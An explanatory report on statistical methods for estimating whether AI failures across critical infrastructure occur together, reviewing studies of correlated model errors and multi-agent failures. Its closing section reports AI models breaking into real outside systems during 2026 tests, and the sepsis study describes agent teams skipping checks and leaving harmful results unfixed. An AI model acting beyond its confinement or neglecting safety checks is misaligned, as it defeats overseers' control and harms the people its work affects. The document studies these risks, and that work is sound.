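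More recent cyberattacks show how a shared supplier can spread harm to organizations that may have no dealings with each other. Roelofsma mentions the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers used a software update to get into many government and company systems, and the Kaseya attack, which reached hundreds of businesses through a product for managing computers remotely. An AI provider that updates the same model for many customers could spread harm in a similar way, though neither attack involved a faulty AI model.

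### How AI could spread failures between infrastructures

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge") looks at these routes in more detail. This August 2026 review by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and covers the security of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, including energy, water, transport, health care and finance.

A cascading failure can start when an attacker corrupts the data behind an AI system that predicts electricity demand. The bad forecast leads the grid to send power to the wrong places, and protective switches disconnect equipment until the outage spreads. The underlying problem predates modern AI. Haimes and colleagues warned in 2008 that connected control systems can pass false data to one another, and that operators may not notice if the values look normal.

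AI could also make failures spread faster. Thapa and colleagues contrast physical failures that take hours to spread, leaving operators time to respond, with automated decisions that can follow each other before anyone has looked at the first. A design that is safe when failures spread slowly could become unsafe when they spread quickly. If a grid's staff need ten minutes to disconnect a faulty agent, they can stop a failure that takes an hour to reach the payments network, but not one that takes ten seconds.

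Shared models are the common cause in the invented example, since one compromised model can affect every operator that uses it. Thapa and colleagues point out that sharing a supplier is an old risk, and that AI increases it because many organisations build on the same few models.

The least obvious way for a failure to spread is through AI systems meant to protect the network. Two of these systems on neighbouring parts of a grid might react to each other's corrections, each making the disturbance worse. Adding safeguards could therefore create a new kind of failure, which testing each safeguard separately would not reveal.

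The evidence for all this is thin. Of the 226 sources the review kept, 157 deal with new capabilities for attack or defence and only 23 with failures that spread between systems, though a source can count under more than one heading. Thapa and colleagues call the evidence on spread "comparatively sparse" and say this is because such cascades are difficult to observe. They also warn that the counts measure the amount of public evidence on each subject, not how often anything happens. Their main illustration is a hypothetical scenario in which a grid operator's AI assistant reads tampered documents and recommends a dangerous switching action.

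The gap may be somewhat narrower than the review suggests, because the review includes accidents only where they overlap with security and so could pass over research on an ordinary faulty update. Its search also ended in January 2026, before several AI incidents that bear on the question. Still, the route is plausible but unmeasured, and the review offers no numbers that an analyst could put into A.

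### Missing data on who uses which model

A dependency map for AI needs to show which models each organisation uses, but the organisation may not know. A hospital might buy scheduling software from a company that rents an AI service from a second company, which runs a model made by a third. Thapa and colleagues report that vendors often give infrastructure operators little information about the AI inside their products. Lists of a system's AI components, known as AI bills of materials, are still immature, so operators can't fully trace what they depend on. Staff also use AI tools that their employers haven't approved, and these would be missing from any official list.

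Knowledge about such systems tends to be spread across different groups. At a workshop in 2005, about 60 experts split into four teams, representing attackers, operators, vendors and policymakers, to identify risks to industrial control systems. According to Haimes, less than 10% of the teams' detailed entries overlapped. A map drawn by only the grid company or only the AI provider would probably have similar gaps.

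Keeping the map up to date would also be difficult. When Haimes gave his talk, the Bureau of Economic Analysis had a budget of more than $80 million a year and updated its most detailed industry tables every five years. That is often enough for coal and railways, because a steelworks can't quickly change what it runs on, but a software company can switch AI models in an afternoon, and a provider can update a model without its customers doing anything.

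A government could start by asking a few essential services, such as the grid, payments and emergency networks, to report which model and version each agent uses, who hosts it, who can change it, and how long the service could run without it. The last answer would help locate a threshold. The reports would need protection, because an attacker could also use a list of every service that relies on one model.

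Such a list would show which networks share a model, but not how often they would fail together. Two agents built on the same model may do such different work that a fault in one never appears in the other. Models from different companies may also fail together if they learned the same mistake from the same data.

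## Statistics of failures that happen together

Nuclear engineers, climate scientists and bankers have had to estimate how often failures occur together, usually with far more data than anyone has for AI. For some questions, though, whether the failures are linked hardly matters.

### Any failure or every failure

Suppose a country faces three AI threats with yearly chances of 2%, 3% and 5% (illustrative numbers), and any one of them would be enough to cause a disaster. If the threats are independent, the chance of at least one is:

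1 − (0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 1 − 0.903 = 9.7%

If the threats are linked, the chance that at least one strikes in a given year can still only be between 5% and 10%. It is highest when no two threats ever strike in the same year, because their chances then add up, and lowest when the two rarer threats strike only in years when the 5% threat does too. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence could therefore overstate the risk by a factor of nearly two, but could understate it by only 0.3 percentage points.

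The running example differs because it concerns the failure of all three networks. If they failed independently, the chance of all three failing in the same year would be one in a million. But knowing only that each network has an illustrative 1% chance of failing in a year, the chance could be anywhere from zero, if all three never fail in the same year, to 1%, if they only ever fail together. The upper limit is ten thousand times the figure for independent failures.

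Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events. This is a fairly small mistake when adding up separate threats, but a much bigger one when relying on several safeguards. If a developer's tests, a monitoring program and human operators each miss one dangerous fault in ten, one in a thousand gets past all three if their misses are independent, but as many as one in ten could if they tend to miss the same faults. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about prevention and recovery, which may rely on the same institutions and infrastructure.

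### The beta-factor model

Nuclear plants have backup pumps and generators that are often of the same make, with the same staff looking after them. The simplest way to allow for this is the beta-factor model. It divides each component's failures into a fraction β, which come from common causes that disable every component in the group, and the remainder, which are independent. If each component fails with probability Q, then for three components:

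P(all three fail) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]³

In the invented country, Q is 1%. If a tenth of each network's failures have a common cause (again an illustrative figure), this gives:

(0.1 × 1%) + (0.9 × 1%)³ = 0.1% + 0.00007% ≈ 0.1%

All three networks would fail together about once in 1,000 years, a thousand times as often as if their failures were independent. The chance that at least one network fails in a given year falls only slightly, from 2.97% to 2.77%.

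Nearly all of the joint risk comes from the first term, βQ, so the details of the independent failures hardly matter. Halving every network's chance of failure would cut the risk of losing all three by a factor of eight if failures were independent. In the beta-factor model, it would only halve that risk, unless engineers also reduced the share of failures with a common cause.

The model is crude. It assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group, so it can't represent a fault that disables the grid and the payments network but not the emergency network. It also treats the components as identical, which is reasonable for two pumps from one factory but less so for a power grid and an ambulance switchboard.

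### Estimating the shared fraction from records

The US nuclear industry more often uses a refinement, the alpha-factor model, which counts how many components each event disables:

αₖ = events in which exactly k components fail ÷ all failure events

*Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives recent estimates from a database that Idaho National Laboratory keeps for the US nuclear regulator. For pairs of motor-driven pumps, about 1.1% of the events in which a pump failed to start involved both pumps. Each of these joint events counts as a failure for both pumps, so they make up roughly 2% of either pump's failures. If the AI agents behaved like these pumps, the chance of losing all three networks would be about 0.02% a year rather than 0.1%. That is still 200 times the chance if the networks failed independently.

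There are reasons to expect shared failures to be more common among AI agents than among pumps. Pumps often fail because a part wears out, and two pumps seldom wear out at the same moment. Software doesn't wear out, and every copy of a faulty model has the same fault. Even among pumps, the shared fraction depends on the cause. Ma and colleagues put it at 1.5% of events for design problems and 3.5% for environmental ones, such as debris or vibration. It also depends on the component. Their starting estimates, made before they add data on particular components, are two to three times higher for strainers, which filter debris out of cooling water, than for components in general.

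Borrowing a high figure can also be a mistake. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, warns that uncertainties in this kind of modelling sometimes lead analysts to overestimate common-cause failures. Its database records failures within a single reactor unit. Using the same fractions for equipment in different units may exaggerate the risk, because the links between units are probably weaker. The invented country's networks are more like separate units, because different organisations own them, give their agents different tasks and may install an update on different days.

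The nuclear estimates have become harder to update because joint failures have become rarer. The database holds 164 common-cause events from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, and only two of those 13 were complete failures of a whole group. Ma and colleagues expect that analysts may need a new method to work with so few events. AI analysts would also have very few severe joint failures to learn from, and they would lack the nuclear industry's decades of earlier records.

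Ma and colleagues also advise against using a shared fraction for every joint failure. If one digital controller operates several pieces of equipment, engineers already know that its failure will disable them all, so they should model that link explicitly. The same applies to a data centre that runs all three networks' agents. The shared fraction is for links that nobody can trace in advance, such as a hidden fault in separate copies of the same software.

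### Copulas and tail dependence

So far each network has either failed or not, but outages range from a few minutes to several weeks. To model sizes as well, statisticians use a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into one joint distribution. Let x be a number of hours of power outage in a year and y a number of hours of payments outage. Then:

P(power outage ≤ x and payments outage ≤ y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y))

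Here F₁(x) is the chance that the power outage lasts no more than x hours, F₂(y) is the chance that the payments outage lasts no more than y hours, and C is the copula. If the outages are independent, C multiplies the two chances. If the years rank in the same order from worst to mildest for both power and payments, C takes the smaller of the two chances. Most real cases lie somewhere between. A copula lets analysts study each network's outages separately, with whatever data they have, and then choose how to link them.

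That choice is difficult because two quantities that are loosely linked in ordinary years can be closely linked in terrible ones. Statisticians call the tendency of extreme values to occur together tail dependence. They usually measure it by the chance that one quantity is extreme given that the other is equally extreme, as the cutoff for "extreme" moves to rarer and rarer events. *Current methods of assessing multiple hazard risks*, a set of slides by Aloïs Tilloy of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, divides the common copulas into two groups. In some, such as the Gumbel copula, extremes stay linked however rare they become. In others, including the Gaussian copula, which takes its pattern of dependence from the bell curve, the link weakens toward zero as the extremes become rarer.

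The Student t copula keeps extreme values linked. One way to produce it is to draw two correlated values from bell curves and multiply both by the same random factor. When that factor is large, both values become extreme at once, much as a bad winter might strain every repair crew in a country. A parameter called the degrees of freedom controls how much the factor varies, and lower numbers produce more joint extremes.

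For a correlation of 0.5 and four degrees of freedom, the tail dependence of the t copula is:

λ = 2 × T₅(−√(5 × (1 − 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.5))) = 2 × T₅(−1.29) = 2 × 0.127 ≈ 0.25

T₅(z) is the chance that a t-distributed quantity with five degrees of freedom, one more than the copula has, falls below z. A Gaussian copula with the same correlation has a tail dependence of zero. The gap opens up gradually:

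| If the power outage is this bad, how likely is an equally rare payments outage in the same year? | Gaussian | Student t |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than in half of all years | 67% | 67% |
| 1-in-100-year outage | 13% | 29% |
| 1-in-1,000-year outage | 5% | 26% |
| 1-in-10,000-year outage | 2% | 26% |
| In the limit | 0% | 25% |

An analyst who looked only at whether each year was better or worse than usual could not tell the two copulas apart. But the Gaussian copula implies that both networks would have a 1-in-1,000-year outage in the same year about once in 18,000 years, while the t copula implies about once in 3,800 years.

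Collecting more data would hardly help with outages this rare. In 1,000 years of records, about ten years would have a 1-in-100-year power outage. In those ten, the Gaussian copula predicts one or two payments outages of the same rarity, and the t copula predicts about three. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size, so analysts have to choose a copula partly on their understanding of the causes. If all three networks run the same AI model, a copula without tail dependence is hard to defend, because the most serious faults in that model are the ones most likely to affect all three.

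### Mortgage securities before 2008

Banks learned how much this choice can matter. In 2000 David Li, a quantitative analyst, published a method that used the Gaussian copula to model how likely borrowers were to default together. It was quick to calculate and needed little more than a correlation for each pair of borrowers. Banks and rating agencies came to rely on it for collateralised debt obligations. These securities pool many debts, which by the mid-2000s were often mortgage bonds, and divide the losses among investors. Investors in the safest slice lose money only if a large part of the pool defaults, so that slice's rating depends on the chance of many defaults at once.

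An example with invented numbers shows why the safest slice of a loan pool is so sensitive to dependence. The pool has 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and the safest slice loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of such a loss is about one in 50 million. Suppose instead that nine years in ten are good, with a 2% chance of default for each loan, and one year in ten is bad, with a 32% chance. Each loan's overall chance of default is still 5%, but the safest slice now loses money in nearly every bad year, or about one year in ten.

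House prices then fell across the United States, many mortgages defaulted together, and many securities with the highest rating lost much of their value. Critics blamed the Gaussian copula, and its lack of tail dependence was a real weakness, but there were others. Lenders had given mortgages to people who could not repay them, so the assumed default rates for single loans were too low. Many of the correlations came from years when house prices were rising. A t copula with the same inputs would have given somewhat more warning but still been wrong.

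An analyst of AI risk could repeat the mistake about correlations. If the grid's agents and the payment agents make unrelated errors during three quiet years, the estimated correlation will be low. But those years might not include a faulty update to the shared model, just as the mortgage data did not include a nationwide fall in house prices.

### How climate scientists measure the links

In a 2019 review, Tilloy and colleagues compared 19 methods for measuring links between natural hazards and sorted them into three families. Stochastic methods, including copulas, describe how likely different combinations of hazards are. Empirical methods fit a rule to past observations, such as the amount of rain that usually sets off a landslide on a certain kind of slope. Mechanistic methods simulate the physical process, for example by calculating how rain soaks into soil until a slope gives way. Of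 the 146 references in the accompanying database, *Data for: A review of quantification methodologies for multi-hazard interrelationships* (2019), only 70 quantify a link between hazards.

Which probability to estimate also depends on how the hazards are linked. In his slides, Tilloy uses the probability that both hazards occur when they have a common origin, such as wind and rain from one storm. When one hazard triggers another or creates the conditions for it, he uses the probability of the second given the first. In the invented country, the probability of both would suit a faulty update, and the conditional probability would suit a power cut that stops payments.

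A study of crops shows how much an earlier condition can change an estimate. Bevacqua and colleagues used weather and satellite data from 1981 to 2018 to test whether spring conditions affect summer crops on farmland between 30 and 55 degrees north. They looked for summers with extremely low leaf area, defined as the lowest 5% of values. The chance of such low leaf area in a dry summer was 10% after a normal spring and 30% after an exceptionally sunny one. If the summer after a sunny spring was hot as well as dry, the chance was 50%. A sunny spring dries out the soil and can also make plants grow early and use up water they will need later. An analyst who considered only the summer would miss this effect. For forests, however, the same method found that including spring conditions did not improve predictions.

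The jump from 10% to 30% needs caution because it assumes spring sunshine four standard deviations above normal. Such springs are very rare, so the figure relies more on a fitted curve than on observations. The study also had only 38 years of data, so it pooled many small areas of farmland to get far more observations than years. But neighbouring fields share the same weather, so a thousand fields in one drought provide much less information than a thousand separate droughts. The same would be true of AI incidents from a thousand companies that all use one model.

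Even long records may cover too few places. *Measuring compound flood potential from river discharge and storm surge extremes* (2020) used simulated data for the whole world and found links between high rivers and high seas in places, such as Madagascar and Vietnam, that earlier global studies based on observations had missed.

The mechanistic family may be the most promising for AI because engineers can repeat an AI failure under controlled conditions, which they can't do with a hurricane. They can copy an AI agent and give it the same faulty update a thousand times in a simulated control room. Such tests could show how often one fault affects agents with different jobs. They would tell us less about what happens outside the control room, where people panic or improvise.

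### Simulating sequences of events

A copula describes a whole year at once and leaves out the order of events. Order matters if one failure makes the next more likely, for example because the engineers who would have prevented it are busy with the first. Analysts can handle this with Monte Carlo simulation, as in the cyber risk model, but with a clock:

1. The computer draws random times for events during a year, using each event's normal rate.
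2. It goes to the earliest event and records the damage.
3. It changes the rates of later events to reflect what has just happened, and draws those events again.
4. It moves to the next event and continues to the end of the year, then starts a new year.

After many thousands of simulated years, the analyst counts how often each combination occurred and how much damage it did. The changes in step 3 can raise or lower the chance of another failure. A power cut might raise the chance of a payments failure for a month, while a frightened government might lower it by freezing all AI updates. A network that is already down can't fail again until someone repairs it.

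A small version is simple enough to calculate by hand. Suppose that, in the invented country, each network has a 10% chance of failing within a month of the first network's failure. If exactly one of them does, the third has a 30% chance of following. All of these numbers are illustrative. After a first failure, there is then an 18% chance that exactly one other network fails directly and a 1% chance that both do:

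P(all three, given a first failure) = 1% + (18% × 30%) = 6.4%

If each network started such a chain in 1% of years, they would all fail together in about 0.19% of years. But this counts some failures twice. The 1% in the example is each network's total chance of failure, including failures that another network sets off. To keep the total at 1%, the chance of a network starting a chain has to come down to about 0.8% a year. The chance of losing all three is then:

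3 × 0.8% × 6.4% ≈ 0.15%, or about once in 650 years

Real analyses can go wrong in the same way, because incident records seldom separate failures that began independently from those that followed another failure. Dang and colleagues warn that nuclear analysts have not settled how to combine linked and single hazards, and this warning applies here too.

In 100,000 simulated years, this example would produce roughly 150 triple failures, enough to estimate their frequency quite closely. That precision can be misleading, because the 10% and 30% are guesses, and simulating another million years would not make them more accurate.

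### Average losses and extreme losses

When losses simply add up, dependence leaves the average total unchanged because of a basic rule of probability:

average(A + B + C) = average(A) + average(B) + average(C)

Suppose each network failure costs $10 billion. The average loss is 3 × 1% × $10 billion, or $0.3 billion a year. If the networks always fail together, the country loses $30 billion about once every 100 years. If they fail separately, it loses $10 billion about once every 33 years. The average loss is the same in both cases, but a government with a $10 billion emergency fund could cover a $10 billion loss and not a $30 billion one.

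The average loss does change if a joint failure costs more than the same failures would separately. In the last column of this table, losing all three networks costs $500 billion. All figures are illustrative.

| How failures are linked | Chance of losing all three in a year | Average yearly loss if losses add up | Average yearly loss if a triple failure costs $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0001% | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
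| A tenth have a common cause | 0.1% | $0.3 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Always together | 1% | $0.3 billion | $5.0 billion |

### What analysts can estimate for AI

A short record without disasters provides almost no evidence about how likely rare joint failures are. If the invented country's networks had run on the same AI model for five years without failing together, the chance of a triple failure could still be as high as 45% a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the annual chance was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without a triple failure. AI models also change so quickly that even a ten-year record would mostly describe systems no longer in use.

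The shared fraction of failures is easier to estimate than the chance of a joint disaster, because minor faults are much more common than severe ones. Suppose engineers trace 40 minor faults in the grid's agents and find that four also appeared in the other two networks. The estimate of β is 10%, with a 95% range from about 3% to 24%. The chance of losing all three networks would then be between roughly 0.03% and 0.24% a year. This range is much narrower than zero to 1%, but it assumes that severe faults are shared as often as minor ones, and they could be shared more often if there is tail dependence. Researchers have also measured how often different AI models make the same mistakes, which gives another starting point for estimating β.

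Experts can help with the rest if they get questions they can answer. Few people have a useful opinion about a correlation coefficient or a copula's degrees of freedom, but a grid engineer may have one about how likely the payment agents are to fail in a week when the grid's agents fail. Asking the question in both directions helps check the answers. If the two networks are equally likely to fail, the chance that payments fail given a grid failure must equal the chance that the grid fails given a payments failure. If an expert then answers 30% to one question and 5% to the other, at least one answer is wrong.

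Copulas will probably be of limited use for AI until there are more data, although Touzet and colleagues include them among the tools that AI risk analysts could adopt. Ferrario, Sanò and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing data-driven methods for climate multi-hazard and multi-risk assessment*, describe Bayesian networks as particularly valuable where data are sparse, because experts can supply the causal links. Bayesian networks fit AI better because they can show an assumed common cause, such as a faulty update, as a separate node, whereas a copula would combine its effect into a single number.

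When even a rough estimate is impossible, an analyst can report bounds. These are wide at first, but facts about pairs of networks can narrow them, because all three networks can't fail together more often than any two of them do. If tests showed that the grid and the emergency network would fail together in at most 0.05% of years, then all three would fail together in at most 0.05% of years, however often the payment network failed.

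Analysts can also test how much the unknown number matters to a decision. In the example where a triple failure costs $500 billion, that is $470 billion more than three separate failures. Suppose the emergency network could switch to an equally reliable AI model for an extra $100 million a year, and that the two models had no faults in common. The switch would prevent the extra damage from common-cause failures, which averages:

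β × 1% × $470 billion = β × $4.7 billion a year

The switch is worthwhile if β is more than about 2%. The government should therefore switch whether a tenth or a third of failures have a common cause, so it doesn't need to know which. If the two models had half their serious faults in common, the switch would prevent only half of these joint failures, and β would have to exceed 4%. The decision then depends on how different the second model is.

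Some governments might prefer not to base such a decision on β. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they compared, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probability estimates with fixed requirements. One such requirement could be that the emergency network may not run on the same AI model as the grid. This rule could waste money if common causes turned out to be rare, but a regulator could enforce it without waiting for 3,000 years of data.

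## Evidence on whether AI failures are linked

Most of the data on common causes come from tests in which many language models answer the same questions. The models make the same mistakes much more often than they would by chance. Experiments on how errors spread between AI agents are newer and smaller, and real incidents are too few and too unevenly reported to give reliable rates.

### Models that make the same mistakes

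In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They used answers from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models) and Hugging Face (349 models). On Helm, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%.

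Models from the same developer shared somewhat more mistakes. So did accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models after correcting for accuracy. The correction matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Their measure removes this chance agreement:

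similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The researchers compared each model with models of similar accuracy from other developers and found that similarity rose with accuracy. They don't know why, though question difficulty seemed to explain little of the increase.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found the same pattern in newer leading models, which it tested as judges of other models' answers. Judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. Using models from different companies may therefore do little to prevent shared mistakes. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one, which anyone can download, was only 0.07, but the open-weight judges were less accurate.

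AI models' forecasts look even more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some of the models' correlation may come from events no forecaster could have foreseen, and the human figures come from earlier research on different questions.

### From correlation to joint failure

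Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula that turns a correlation, ρ, into the chance that two models are wrong together:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' separate chances of being wrong. In the study, 15 open-weight models judged whether claims were true, and their verdicts were read from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the verdicts were read a second way.

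Moving the invented country's emergency network to a different model could help more than this result suggests. Errors in this test were common, so two models would often have been wrong together even if their errors were unrelated. When failures are rare, nearly all joint failures come from the correlation. If two networks each have the illustrative 1% chance of failing in a year, cutting ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance of losing both by about a quarter, from 0.37% to 0.27%.

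For three networks, correlations between pairs are not enough. If each pair failed together in 0.37% of years, all three could fail together in anywhere from none to 0.37% of years. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general version of this point and then counts joint failures directly, using up to 67 models from 21 providers:

| Task | Questions | Questions that every model got wrong |
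|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
| Harder mathematics | 298 | 13 (4.4%) |
| Programming | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
| Science, multiple choice | 130 | 0 |
| Science, free answers | 79 | 10 (12.7%) |

All 67 models failed on 17 of the 330 mathematics questions, or 5.2%. A Gaussian copula fitted to every pair of models predicted only 2.3%, and a copula with tail dependence predicted 2.6%. Chen attributes the gap to a few questions that cause every model to fail at once, much like the common causes in the beta-factor model, and no statistic about pairs can represent that. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 could also be mistakes in the answer key, which would make every model look wrong.

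The science results suggest that multiple-choice tests miss failures shared by every model. When the models had to write their own answers to 79 of the questions, they all failed on 10, although at least one model had answered each of those 79 correctly in multiple-choice form. With 50 models choosing among a few options, at least one will probably guess correctly, so the leaderboard studies could understate how often all models fail on the same question.

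*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested whether a majority vote among 15 models would catch errors. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so the wrong answer often won the vote.

### Why shared test mistakes say little about catastrophes

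In all these studies, every model answered the same question, but the invented country's agents do different jobs. A model's errors in electrical switching might black out a city without affecting payments. Mistakes on tests are also common and harmless. A mistake becomes a severe failure only if the agent has the authority to act on it and operators, software limits and backups all fail to stop it.

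However, the tests leave out some of the most worrying common causes of failure. Each study uses fixed versions of its models, so it can't measure the effects of an update that introduces the same fault everywhere at once, an outage at the provider, or an attack using an input that makes every copy of a model fail.

A correlation of 0.4 on test questions could therefore overestimate or underestimate β, the shared fraction of severe failures. The studies do give good reason to doubt any estimate that sets β to zero on the grounds that the models come from different companies.

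### Errors that pass between agents

Agents can agree on a wrong answer because they run on similar models or because they copy one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls both "false consensus". Using varied models helps with the first problem but may not stop agents from copying.

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared an error shared by every AI agent in a team with one that had to spread from a single agent. The researchers built six kinds of team, including chains, debates and voting groups, from three models in the Qwen family. The teams answered questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. When the researchers put a factual error into the input that all the agents shared, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When they gave the error to only one agent, accuracy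 fell by about 2 to 4 points. The other agents mostly ignored or outvoted the mistaken one, but they had no such protection when all of them started from the same false information.

Yu and colleagues also measured how much each agent's output changed when its input contained an error, then combined the measurements along the paths between agents. Their equation, which has the same form as the inoperability input-output model, adds the error that reaches each agent from outside to the error that other agents pass on. Its predictions ranked different teams and errors in nearly the right order, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. A simpler method that ignored the paths scored 0.47. About 100 measurements per agent gave fairly stable estimates.

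This is the closest anyone has come to measuring the entries in a dependency table for AI agents. But the method was better at ranking the effects than at predicting their size, and another AI model did the scoring. The errors studied, such as passing on a wrong date from Wikipedia, are also very different from an agent opening the wrong switch.

Researchers disagree about whether the layout of connections between AI agents affects how errors spread. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) treats an error like an infection, which spreads at first if the rate at which agents adopt it, multiplied by a measure of how connected they are, exceeds the rate at which they correct it. Errors took over quickly in dense networks and in those with a central hub. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) simulated up to 10,000 agents and found that a standard measure of connectedness did not explain the outcome.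 With four of the eight AI models it tested, whole populations of agents confidently adopted false claims. Until there is better evidence, cutting connections between agents is a doubtful safeguard if the AI model they run on easily accepts false claims.

### Diffusion of responsibility

A team can also fail because no member checks the work as a whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers on the same programming jobs, with all agents running on the same Claude model. One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both, so the agents had to choose between them.

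With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 or less for two weaker ones. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other models. A developer who tested only the news task would have had no warning of the sepsis gap.

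Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they noticed fewer harmful results. When they did notice one, they were less likely to fix it if it lay outside their own part of the work. In the researchers' statistical analysis, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis job, but the link was weaker on the news job.

The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Even then, one model was still 8 points behind on the news job. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The study covers only Claude models, and the gap partly reflects how teams weighed conflicting goals, since the teams that missed more patients also saved more money.

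### Agents that share a resource

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that lack a common goal because they serve different people and compete for something scarce. They ran 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models from three companies. In each scenario, they compared a single coordinator serving everyone with a group of agents, one for each person.

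The coordinator did better in all four settings. In one, researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Teams that could not communicate achieved 7%. Larger teams did worse partly because many agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

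The remedies depended on the setting:

- For the computing budget, adding a lead agent raised the scores of teams of every size, and a lead told to put the most valuable jobs first beat the coordinator in teams of four and eight.
- At a fully booked clinic, where agents had to find appointments for urgent patients, clearer instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator managed 84.3%.
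- In group orders and bookings, agents often completed the purchase before reading a message that had already arrived. The researchers reran failed orders with a rule that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, and 73% then met the request. Simply rerunning them fixed 46%.

Even a small difference between agents can help a group complete more jobs. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), the nine agents in each group used the same model and saw the same record. Giving each agent a different number raised the jobs completed from 6.0 to 7.25 out of eight with one model and from 5.0 to 7.25 with another. Giving them all the same number did not help. Agents using a third model made the same choice whatever the numbers.

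Disaster planners could try several of these remedies, but a coordinator has a drawback that the experiments did not measure. If one agent allocated emergency power among hospitals, phone masts and water pumps, they would no longer compete for it, which would remove one link between their failures. But a fault in that agent would affect all of them, creating a common cause of failure.

### The CrowdStrike outage

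The clearest recent example of a shared supplier causing failures across many organisations is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which did not involve an AI fault. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of all those running Windows. Because large organisations used the software, the damage reached airlines, banks, hospitals and some emergency call centres on the same day.

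The CrowdStrike outage was a common-cause failure, because the same update disabled computers at airlines and hospitals and the failure did not spread between them. It led to cascading failures, such as at Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-assignment software could not catch up. Other US airlines recovered sooner. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many computers by hand. Apple and Linux machines kept working, so having different systems helped.

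A faulty AI update might take longer to notice than a crashed computer, because it may only make an agent's decisions slightly worse. But one outage isn't enough to estimate how often faulty updates happen. The AI provider in the invented country could also avoid much of the damage by updating one network at a time.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage.

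Five large outages in a week could be chance, depending on how common such outages are. If they happen at random and average one a week, a week with five or more would occur about once every five years. If they average one every two weeks, it would occur about once a century. There is no agreed count of large outages, and news outlets may report an outage that they would normally ignore when several others have just made headlines.

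The outages may also be indirectly linked to AI. AI systems have been finding many security flaws, and organisations are hurrying to install the fixes, which can break things. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such patching. If hurried patching also caused some of the other outages, they shared a cause with it even though no AI system had failed. An analyst who counted only AI malfunctions would miss this link. Patching more slowly would not necessarily be safer, because attackers could use the flaws in the meantime.

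### Break-ins during AI tests

In 2026, models from several developers entered real outside systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which a configuration error connected Claude models to the internet when they were believed to be confined to a simulation. CNN (August 2026) reported a similar case at Meta, and The Indian Express (September 2026) reported others at Google.

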